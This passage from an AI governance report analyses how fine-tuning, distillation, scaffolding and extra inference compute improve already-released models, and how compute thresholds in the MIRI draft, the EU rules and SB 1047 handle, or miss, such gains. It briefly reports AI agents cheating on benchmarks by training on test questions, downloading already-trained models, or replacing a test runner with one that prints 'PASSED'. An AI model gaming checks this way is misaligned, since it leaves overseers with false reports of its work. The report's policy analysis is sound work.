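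Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely got right and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Training raised its first-attempt score by 2.1 points, but the original model solved more distinct problems in 64 tries.

The evidence for new skills comes mostly from agents, which take several steps and react to what they find. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 tries per question, the original model could answer 77 of 100 questions and the trained model 81. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions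 reduced the number to 73. These differences are small. The model trained with reinforcement learning answered only five questions that the original could not, and failed one that the original could answer.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in an agent built on the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air. The trained agent did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. But Yue and colleagues found that base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so sixteen may be too few to show whether the original model could do so.

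How much fine-tuning can improve an older model seems to depend on the task. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on three tests of agents. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of tasks that the model never solved fell from 78% to 40% on one test, but rose from 29% to 43% on another that simulates online shopping. Developers can also combine reinforcement learning with help from a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving a model a little of this help on problems that it always fails. Once some attempts succeed, reinforcement learning can make success more frequent. A base model's score over many attempts is therefore a useful estimate of what it could do after fine-tuning, but not an upper limit.

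Training can also make a model more dangerous just by making it more reliable. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If training raises its success rate per step to 99%, it completes the attack 82% of the time, even though it hasn't learned to do any new steps.

Regulators may be able to learn how fine-tuning will affect a model from copies of it that others have already trained. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined eighteen post-training runs on two small base models. Runs on the same base model tended to improve the same problems, while the two base models improved on rather different ones. The base model's own scores predicted only a minority of the gains, and results from copies already trained predicted them better. This supports doing one thorough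 study of each original model, provided the study includes actual training.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a ten-point gain in mathematics with a ten-point gain in biology. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting both into training compute. They asked how much more compute a developer would have needed to reach the same score without the enhancement:

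compute-equivalent gain = compute needed without the enhancement ÷ compute actually used in the original training

Suppose a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scores 40% on a test, and fine-tuning raises its score to 55%. If an ordinary model would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to score 55%, the fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain of five.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving trained models from the time of GPT-3 and its early successors. Most improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. Training a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations was equivalent to about a tenfold increase and used about 2.5%. If that held for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tuning it with 2.5 × 10²² FLOP would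 match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. This fine-tuning would use a quarter of the compute MIRI's limit allows for altering an old model.

These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers instead of running experiments. A gain on one test may not carry over to others. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions raised its scores on tests of that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it brought no gain on many other language tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies initial training, adds that the gain from a better method can depend on how much compute the developer uses. A figure from a small model in 2023 may therefore be wrong for a trillion-parameter model today.

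### A thousand examples in 26 minutes

More recent work mostly reports test scores. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) report one of the cheapest large improvements. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 59,029 questions, mainly in mathematics and science, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that two Qwen models could already answer. From the rest, they chose 1,000 that covered many fields and tended to need long reasoning.

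Training on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered. The examples contained 4.7 million tokens, and the researchers went through them five times. The usual formula gives:

6 × 32 billion × 23.5 million ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Sixteen H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 26 minutes would do 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the true figure is probably between the two. A round estimate of 10¹⁹ FLOP is one ten-thousandth of MIRI's limit for altering an old model. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip, the final training run would have cost about $14.

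| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | With longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

The last column adds a technique that makes the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise stop, which uses more inference compute. Even without it, the model went from solving 8 of the 30 AIME problems to 15 (50%). OpenAI's o1-preview, a closed reasoning model released four months earlier, scored 44.6% on AIME. However, o1-preview was still well ahead in science, with 73.3% on GPQA.

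AIME has only 30 problems, so that result is imprecise, but the scores rose on all three tests. The choice of examples mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool, it scored only 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 took 56 times as many GPU-hours as training on the chosen 1,000 and gave a score of 53.3%, which was only a little higher.

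The model probably didn't learn much new mathematics from only a thousand examples, and an AI grader judged just 53.6% of their solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues think the original model had already learned to reason from the large amount of reasoning in its first training run, and that the examples activated this ability.

A week later, they repeated the training with the same model and questions, but with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a better teacher. The score on AIME 2025, a newer version of the exam, rose from 26.7% to 50.0% without the longer-reasoning trick. Someone holding an old model could retrain it this way whenever a better teacher became available.

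### What newer methods do for older models

AI agents can now do some of this retraining themselves. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an experiment from November in which each agent had ten hours and one chip to improve a small base model from 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 raised the average score across four base models and seven tests from 7.5% to 32.9%. The chip could have done at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in ten hours.

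The comparison overstates the agents' skill, since raw base models often do badly because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which introduced the test, reports that the developers' own post-trained versions of the four models average 51.1%. Agents sometimes beat those versions on individual tasks. They also sometimes cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or downloading a version the developer had already post-trained.

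People with more resources can post-train a model better than its original developer did. Senghaas and colleagues trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air with supervised examples and reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200 chips. The resulting model scored 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, beating Z.ai's own post-trained version by 8%.

Smaller repairs can help too. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* that their 14-billion-parameter model reasoned for so long that it reached its context limit on 60% of LiveCodeBench problems. They trained it to stop reasoning after 30,000 tokens, and its score rose from 28.6% to 42.5%.

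Gains are often smaller when the developer has already trained a model thoroughly. *Thomson* (2026) reports that post-training raised the average score of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, from about 65% to 71.9% across four groups of tests. Further training can also make a model worse. In *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents tried to improve models that handle sound and video. About half of the average results were worse than the starting model's, and the largest average gain for any agent was 0.73 points.

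These studies used different tests, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Still, fine-tuning probably raises performance most in models released before developers learned to train reasoning well, such as Llama 3.1-405B.

### The cost of a full reasoning model

Reinforcement learning at the scale of leading developers requires far more compute than the s1 run, which took seven GPU-hours. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, about 5% of the model's total compute. At full 16-bit speed, the chips would have done 5 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. No training run reaches full speed, but this one would have passed MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP if the chips averaged more than a fifth of that speed. The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from December 2025, took four weeks on 200 GPUs, or 134,400 GPU-hours.

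Lambert argues that the idea of post-training as merely drawing out a model's existing skills now fits only light post-training, not the heavy training behind the best reasoning models. A limit that blocked heavy runs would therefore do some good, even if it missed light ones.

But distillation lets others copy much of what a heavy training run achieves. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples from R1, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, well above s1's best score of 56.7%. On AIME 2025, however, it scored 49.6%, while the improved s1 scored 50.0% after training on 1,000 examples from R1. For some skills at least, one developer's expensive run can save others nearly all of the cost.

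### Testing the limits on modification

Three existing or proposed rules set a point at which a modification becomes too large or makes a new model. MIRI's limit is 10²³ FLOP, and the European Commission's test is one-third of the original training compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 set its threshold at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning, at a cost above $10 million. A model modified less than that would have counted as a derivative, for which the original developer kept some responsibility, while anyone who fine-tuned a model past the threshold would have become the developer of a new model with its own duties.

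Only MIRI's rule would prohibit anything. The other two determine who must comply with safety rules, but a ban could use their thresholds. The table applies all three to real training runs, as if an outsider had carried out each one. The compute for the two Hermes 4 models was calculated with the formula. Teknium and colleagues trained them on 56 billion tokens, starting from Llama 3.1 models that were then a year old.

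| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | MIRI draft | EU: above one-third? | SB 1047: above 3 × 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | about 10¹⁹ | allowed | no | no |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2.4 × 10²² | needs approval | no | no |
| Hermes 4 405B | 1.4 × 10²³ | banned | no | no |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | up to 5 × 10²³ | probably banned | no | no |

No run in the table would meet the European or Californian threshold. Hermes 4 405B used about 0.4% of the compute Meta used to train the original model. SB 1047's clause also applied only to fine-tuned versions of models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. None of the open-weight models with known compute in the earlier table used that much compute.

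A limit set as a fraction of the original training compute also allows more compute for modifying larger models. One-third of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. For Phi-4, one-third is only 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Europe's rule makes sense for deciding when a modifier has done enough work to count as a developer, but in a ban it would allow the most modification of the strongest models.

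The two heaviest runs exceed MIRI's fixed limit. The draft also usefully restricts runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list that the treaty's technical body maintains. An inspector could therefore refuse a new reinforcement learning method even if the run was below the fixed limit. But the draft would need a rule for adding runs together, because somebody could divide the training of Hermes 4 405B into fourteen runs of just under 10²² FLOP, saving the weights after each and continuing later. If inspectors treated these as separate runs, none would need approval. SB 1047's clause and the one-third test also leave it unclear how to count a chain of small modifications by different people.

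A company could remedy this for its own models by recording the total compute spent on each copy since its release. But people share altered copies freely, often without keeping such records, and an inspector with only the weights couldn't reconstruct the total.

Memory would limit some unregistered training. Common methods need roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so 16 H100s have enough memory to fully train a model with about 80 billion parameters. Fully retraining Llama 3.1-405B would take about five times as much. But a holder can freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, as Zhai and colleagues did with their 7-billion-parameter model. This needs much less memory, though it may not change the model as deeply as full retraining would.

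### The teacher's compute

All three thresholds measure the modification, and none clearly includes the compute used to train a teacher model. The 10¹⁹ FLOP figure for s1 excludes all the compute Google used to develop Gemini, as well as the compute used to have Gemini answer 59,029 questions.

The distinction between running a model and training one creates a similar gap. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts and learns from the results, and MIRI's definition of a training run covers this process. But somebody could instead use a permitted model to generate a million solutions, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them the following month. Generating the solutions would look like ordinary use, so a limit on training compute might count only the fine-tuning. Teknium and colleagues did something close to this for Hermes 4, using about a thousand automatic checkers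 to select successful answers.

Lowering the limit enough to stop s1 would leave hardly any room for ordinary fine-tuning. The accountancy firm's fine-tuning took about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly half of what the formula gives for s1. Officials could instead test the strongest altered copies and use the compute limit mainly against the heavy runs that most people have no reason to attempt.

They could also restrict access to teacher models. The operator of a closed model can hide its reasoning, limit each customer's use, and close the accounts of people who appear to be collecting training data. Nobody can impose these limits on a strong open-weight model that people already have. If the law spares such a model, its holders can use it to improve every weaker model that the law allows.

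Deleting the teacher model would not remove outputs that people had already saved. The thousand examples used to fine-tune s1 would take up roughly 20 megabytes as plain text, and anyone can download them. A law that required people to delete a model's weights would also have to specify whether they could keep the model's outputs and train on them.

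## How much do scaffolding and more computing time add?

How much a model gains from scaffolding and extra inference compute depends heavily on the task. The extra compute helps as much as a tenfold increase in training compute on some tasks and adds almost nothing on others.

### One bug, two ways

Suppose the accountancy firm's invoicing program crashes whenever a client has two addresses. An employee pastes the error message and one file of code into a chat window and asks a downloaded model for a fix. The model cannot see the rest of the program or run anything, so it guesses how the other files use the address. The fix stops the crash, but payment reminders now go to the wrong address.

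An agent scaffold gives the same model a command line. The model searches the program for every use of an address, writes a short test that reproduces the crash, edits the code and runs the firm's existing tests. One test fails, and the error points to the reminders. The model reasons about this at length and tries again. When the record of its work grows too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. The scaffold can also run ten copies of the model on the bug, have another copy review their fixes, and keep one that passes every test.

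*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives an extreme example of how much search can add. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible future moves. With the same weights but without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional. Go suits search unusually well because a computer can simulate any sequence of moves exactly and see who wins.

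### Many attempts and a checker

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have a model attempt the same problem many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested an open-weight coding model on 300 real software issues from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time, which was built on closed models, solved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the open-weight model solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost $51.

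If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 250 tries (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If it has no chance, more tries don't help. The Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 tries each.

The 56% figure relies on the benchmark's tests to identify the successful fixes. Without such tests, somebody would have to find the good fix among hundreds of bad ones. Brown and colleagues measured this problem on mathematics questions, using a small Llama model. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

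The checker also has to be hard to fool, since more attempts mean more chances to fool it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent could pass the original version of the benchmark without fixing anything, by replacing the program that ran the tests with one that printed "PASSED".

Repeated attempts therefore raise some dangers more than others. A hacker can see at once whether an attack on a test machine worked. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would need a laboratory to check each of the model's suggestions, and could not check ten thousand of them. AI research falls in between, because a computer can score an experiment automatically but may need hours or days of chip time to run it.

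### The same model in different scaffolds

Companies advertise their scaffolds, also called harnesses, as a way to get better results from the same model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested this claim with seven models, six of them from Chinese developers, in three widely used scaffolds. They also reran the combinations unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance.

Most differences between scaffolds were small. On a set of 445 software tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome on about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, about the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. The scaffold OpenCode was an exception with two models. It scored 8 to 9 points below the others with a Qwen model, whose answers it cut off when they grew too long, and 14 points above one of the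 others with a DeepSeek model. Costs varied more, by three to four times for one model.

Dan and colleagues likewise found that for open-weight models, the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of their tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% in Anthropic's much more elaborate Claude Code.

Other comparisons show much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points in the same switch. Liu and Han cite a similar case, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal effort and 73.4% when they connected it properly. These results are compatible with the smaller ones because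 a badly fitting scaffold can hide most of what a model can do, but once a model has a decent scaffold, a more elaborate one usually adds only a few points.

A better model usually adds more than a better scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one scaffold's score on software tasks rose from 49.0% to 73.2% when its users replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4. For models of the same generation, it attributes only 2–4 points to the scaffold. *Position* (2026) gives 4–10 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

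Using several scaffolds together may help more than choosing the best one. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. The model must have solved six of those only in the first scaffold and six only in the second, so a person who ran both and could recognise a correct result would have had 38 of 39. A second attempt in the same scaffold would probably have produced part of this gain.

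### Larger budgets

AISI has run the most careful tests of what extra computing time does. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six closed models on five benchmarks in one scaffold. They raised the token limit, let the models summarise their earlier work to keep going, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table compares each benchmark's usual limit with the raised one.

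| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

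The FrontierMath figure is rough, since the test had only twelve problems and the models differed widely. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. But on HealthBench, the models used up to 600 times as many tokens with almost no improvement. They had no way to test their advice, and some reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

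On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told only whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without that feedback.

Models are much better at hacking when they can use more tokens. All ten models that AISI tested on hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens, has an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it has the same chance of completing a task that takes a person about four hours.

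Newer models gained more than older ones from large computing budgets. This matters for a grandfather clause written now, because the best open-weight models of late 2026 are probably about as capable as the newest closed models tested, which date from early 2026.

Longer tasks cost more. AISI found that work a person could do in an hour takes a model millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. At GLM-5.2's price on The Last Ones, a billion tokens would cost roughly $460. A criminal group or most small businesses could easily afford that.

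### The exchange rate between training and inference

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated, for several techniques, how far running an existing model for longer can replace training a better one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their figures, three of which appear below as multiples.

| Technique | Training compute saved, at most | Extra inference compute needed |
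|---|---|---|
| Searching ahead, as in Go | 40 times | 40 times |
| Many attempts, expensive checking | 10 times | 28 times |
| Many attempts, cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to cut training compute about tenfold in exchange for somewhat more than a tenfold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI later noted that this trade works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

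A newer estimate, from Ruiloba Portilla's (2026) MIRI fellowship project *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, covers reasoning models. It compares how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives the rate as 1.4 factors of ten, which would be 25 times, but the token counts give about 1.2. The actual increase in computing may be smaller still, because a smaller model does less arithmetic for each token.

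How much a model gains from each extra token also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every budget. It gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller model on a scientific programming test, but gained less than the smaller model on a test of how well agents use tools.

Epoch AI used the exchange rate to argue that developers should spend similar amounts on training and inference. A ban would upset that balance, because holders could no longer train a better model. They might pay for inference that no company would find worthwhile today.

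### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, wrote that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. In Ord's example, a law with a training-compute limit between those figures would treat the two models differently even though they could do the same things.

If replacing each factor of ten in training takes 14 to 25 times the inference, a thousandfold saving in training would take about 3,000 to 16,000 times the inference. Ord's figure is therefore reasonable if the rate holds that far, but Ruiloba Portilla doubts that it does. In every half-year's data, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. Ord accepts that such plateaus exist but points out that companies keep finding ways to raise the number of tokens at which they begin.

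Ruiloba Portilla's analysis leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, and the figures from Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that these can replace much more training compute where answers are easy to check. So a gain equivalent to about ten times the training compute seems realistic for many reasoning tasks, while a thousandfold gain is plausible mainly for tasks like hacking and programming, at great expense. Even the smaller gain would make a model trained at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP about as capable as one trained at the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

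Ord thinks inference scaling would make open-weight models somewhat less important overall. If a model is useful only with a lot of computing, free weights save its users little money. But this applies to people who want to run a model millions of times. Someone who wants help with a single weapon needs a model to do well on only a few tasks and can spend heavily on each, so more models become good enough for that purpose.

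Ord's position softened during 2025. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), the first version of the argument, warned that inference scaling could "derail" governance based on training thresholds. The October report calls inference scaling a complication and says governments do not need to abandon the thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training.

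Holders could also make these gains permanent by repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own best answers. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, but Ord notes that no laboratory had clearly made the method work for language models by late 2025.

### A gain that leaves no trace in the file

Suppose a ban exempts GLM-5.3, and someone builds a scaffold that runs it a thousand times on each target and keeps the attacks that work. An inspector who compared that person's copy of the model with the original would find them identical, and a cap on training compute would not apply because the person did no training. The model would stay on the approved list even though the scaffold made it much better at hacking than when officials approved it.

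The MIRI draft has this gap because its definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting. Scher and colleagues write that an invention that made much better use of inference could threaten the whole agreement, perhaps with little warning. The head of the treaty's technical body could respond at once by tightening the limits on chips or research, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep them.

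### Limiting chips

Since inference needs hardware, a law could restrict how many chips each person may use without supervision. The limit would have to be very low to matter. Assuming two operations per active parameter for each token, sixteen H100s running at a tenth of their full speed could process about 1.8 billion tokens a day with DeepSeek-V3, enough for eighteen full-length attempts at The Last Ones.

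Halving the number of chips would only make people wait twice as long. Somebody with a deadline would have to use half the tokens, but if a tenfold increase in tokens adds about 12 points, as on FrontierMath, halving them loses only about 3.5. People can also spread separate attempts over many small sites, because the copies of the model don't need to exchange much data. Ord expects this to make data centre monitoring and chip export controls less effective.

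Large registered facilities are easier to control. The MIRI draft would let inspectors cap the speed of these facilities' chips to tell inference from training. Inspectors could use the same caps to ration inference, though this would also slow hospitals and other harmless users.

### Rules on use

Governments could instead regulate what people do with a permitted model. They might forbid its use in AI research, or require a licence to run large numbers of agents without human supervision. *Beyond Training* argues that some such regulation is necessary, and sorts the possible tools into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It also criticises engineers and policy researchers for mostly working on these tools separately.

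Monitoring would most naturally start with companies that rent out models, since they already count each customer's tokens for billing, and many AI companies look for attempts to make biological weapons. A law could make them identify anyone who buys more than, say, a billion tokens a month. But customers could avoid this by splitting their purchases between companies or running the model on their own machines. Checking the content of the work would be more informative than counting tokens, but it would expose confidential material, such as the tax records that the accountancy firm's agent handles. The content would also be hard to interpret, since a security team testing its own network and a criminal attacking it may give the model nearly the same instructions.

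Licensing the scaffolds themselves looks less promising. Popular ones get more than two new versions a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite, so a list of approved versions would go out of date almost immediately. The list would also achieve little, because Kimi K3's results in mini-SWE-agent show that a strong model needs only a very simple scaffold for some difficult work, and a competent programmer could write one privately.

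### Testing with a good scaffold

Ord suggests two ways to adapt the thresholds. The first is to set a lower training limit for models that developers have trained to reason at length. This would be awkward to apply to released models, because a holder can add long reasoning to an ordinary model with a few minutes of fine-tuning. The second is to judge models by capability tests that assume a large inference budget. The code of practice for Europe's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account.

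Such tests are the most useful of these responses for deciding which released models to spare, because officials can run them without monitoring anyone. Officials would need to give each model a suitable scaffold, allow many attempts where a checker exists, and keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. AISI is trying to work out how large a budget is enough and whether runs with smaller budgets can predict the result. At GLM-5.2's price, 250 attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $11,500, which officials could afford for each important original model.

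The choice of scaffold would still cause disputes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings match across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another, so a model might fail the legal test with one scaffold and pass with another. The paper recommends using several scaffolds. Officials could then use each model's highest score, but chance would inflate it, since ten identical runs of one model have differed by up to six points. That bias may be acceptable in a test for danger, because an attacker can also try several scaffolds and keep whatever works.

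Testers can't use a scaffold that nobody has invented yet. If a much better one appeared two years into the ban, a model could suddenly exceed the danger threshold even though the people running it had never altered it, and officials would have to decide whether those people were now breaking the law.

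## How much margin should a threshold leave, and should it move?

A law could allow for later improvements by setting the line well below the level that officials consider dangerous. Suppose they judge that models trained with D FLOP are dangerous as released. If fine-tuning improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by f would, and scaffolding (including longer running time) as much as multiplying it by s, then:

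highest permitted training compute = D ÷ (f × s)

The studies described in the last two sections found gains from almost nothing to more than twentyfold, depending on the task. Suppose, purely for illustration, that D = 10²⁶, f = 10 and s = 5. The line is then 10²⁶ ÷ 50, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A holder who improved a model at that line in both ways would have a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

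The gains may also grow. If the combined gain from fine-tuning and scaffolding doubled every year, it would rise from 50 to 1,600 in five years, and the threshold would have to fall to about 6 × 10²². Llama 3.1-8B would exceed the threshold after one year, and Phi-4 and Llama 2-70B after two. Of the models in the earlier table whose training compute is known, only the smallest K2-Horizon would still be legal after five. If the gains from fine-tuning and scaffolding each doubled every year, the combined gain would quadruple every year, and the threshold would have to fall to about 2 × 10²¹ in five years.

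### How much depends on the assumptions

The next table changes one number at a time and applies the result to the same nine models.

| Assumption changed | Line (FLOP) | Models people could keep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁴ | Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4, Llama 2-70B, K2-Horizon 0.9B |
| D = 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²³ | K2-Horizon 0.9B |
| D = 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁵ | All except Llama 3.1-405B |
| f = 3 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | All except DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.1-405B |
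| f = 30 | 6.7 × 10²³ | K2-Horizon 0.9B |
| s = 1 | 10²⁵ | All except Llama 3.1-405B |
| s = 20 | 5 × 10²³ | K2-Horizon 0.9B |

The threshold ranges from 1.7 × 10²² with the strictest of these numbers, which would ban all nine models, to 3.3 × 10²⁶ with the most lenient, which would ban none. The rule makes the assumptions explicit, but people who disagree about them could use it to defend almost any threshold.

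D is the hardest number to defend. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before someone trains it, and that nobody knows how to measure whether it could set off catastrophically dangerous AI development without human help. Governments may learn where the threshold was only after passing it, so Barnett recommends acting early.

D also depends on a model's age. Newer models get more out of the same compute, so a single D will be too strict for old models or too lenient for new ones. Officials could set a separate D for each release year. If 10²⁶ were right for models from 2024 and training efficiency tripled annually, D for 2026 models would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, and their threshold would be 2.2 × 10²³.

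The factors also differ between dangers. Extra attempts, for example, help much more with hacking than with biology. Officials might need a separate threshold for each, and a model would have to qualify under both.

Multiplying f by s can also count the same gain twice. In the s1 experiment, fine-tuning worked partly by teaching the model to reason for longer, so making it reason even longer added much less. But gains can reinforce each other, since a model that has learned to reason well may make better use of a large token budget. Davidson and colleagues noted that researchers did not know how broad the combined gains from several enhancements would be. Testers could fine-tune a model, put it in a good scaffold and measure the combined effect instead of multiplying f by s.

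### A margin in test scores

Officials can apply the same rule to test results. Among the three Llama 3.1 models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about nine more points on Epoch's capability score, so a fiftyfold margin equals about 16 points. If officials considered a score of 160 dangerous, they would set the threshold at 144. People would have to delete DeepSeek-V4-Pro (150) and GLM-5.2 (153), but could keep gpt-oss-120b (141) and Llama 3.1-405B (129). The conversion is rough because it comes from one family of models and a score for general ability, but the score ranks the models more sensibly than compute does. It also covers GLM-5.2, whose training compute is unknown.

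If officials tested fine-tuned versions in good scaffolds, the results would already include what people can do today, and the margin would only need to cover methods nobody has invented yet. With yearly doubling, the margin would be a factor of four for two years (about six points) or 32 for five years (about 14 points).

AI companies already use margins like this in their own safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer as saying it may adjust its alert threshold if fast progress means "our safety buffer is no longer adequate". It scored the developer 25% for how it accounts for post-training, and called for more detail on the enhancements it used and any forecasts behind the buffer.

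### Progress in training new models

Better pretraining methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute. This weakens limits on new training but does not change models that have already been released. A released model improves only when people find better post-training or scaffolding, or when better hardware lets them run it for longer at the same cost.

Most of the measurements concern new models. Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The MIRI draft's threefold yearly reduction comes from this estimate.

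Newer estimates are higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, Scher measured how fast the least compute any model had used to reach it fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. These figures include gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out.

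A critic replied that the method was unreliable because the results for individual capability levels ran from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the high figures. Scher removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. But newer models may score better partly because their developers trained them for the tests, and the method ignores the extra inference compute that reasoning models use. Scher's own overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 200-fold.

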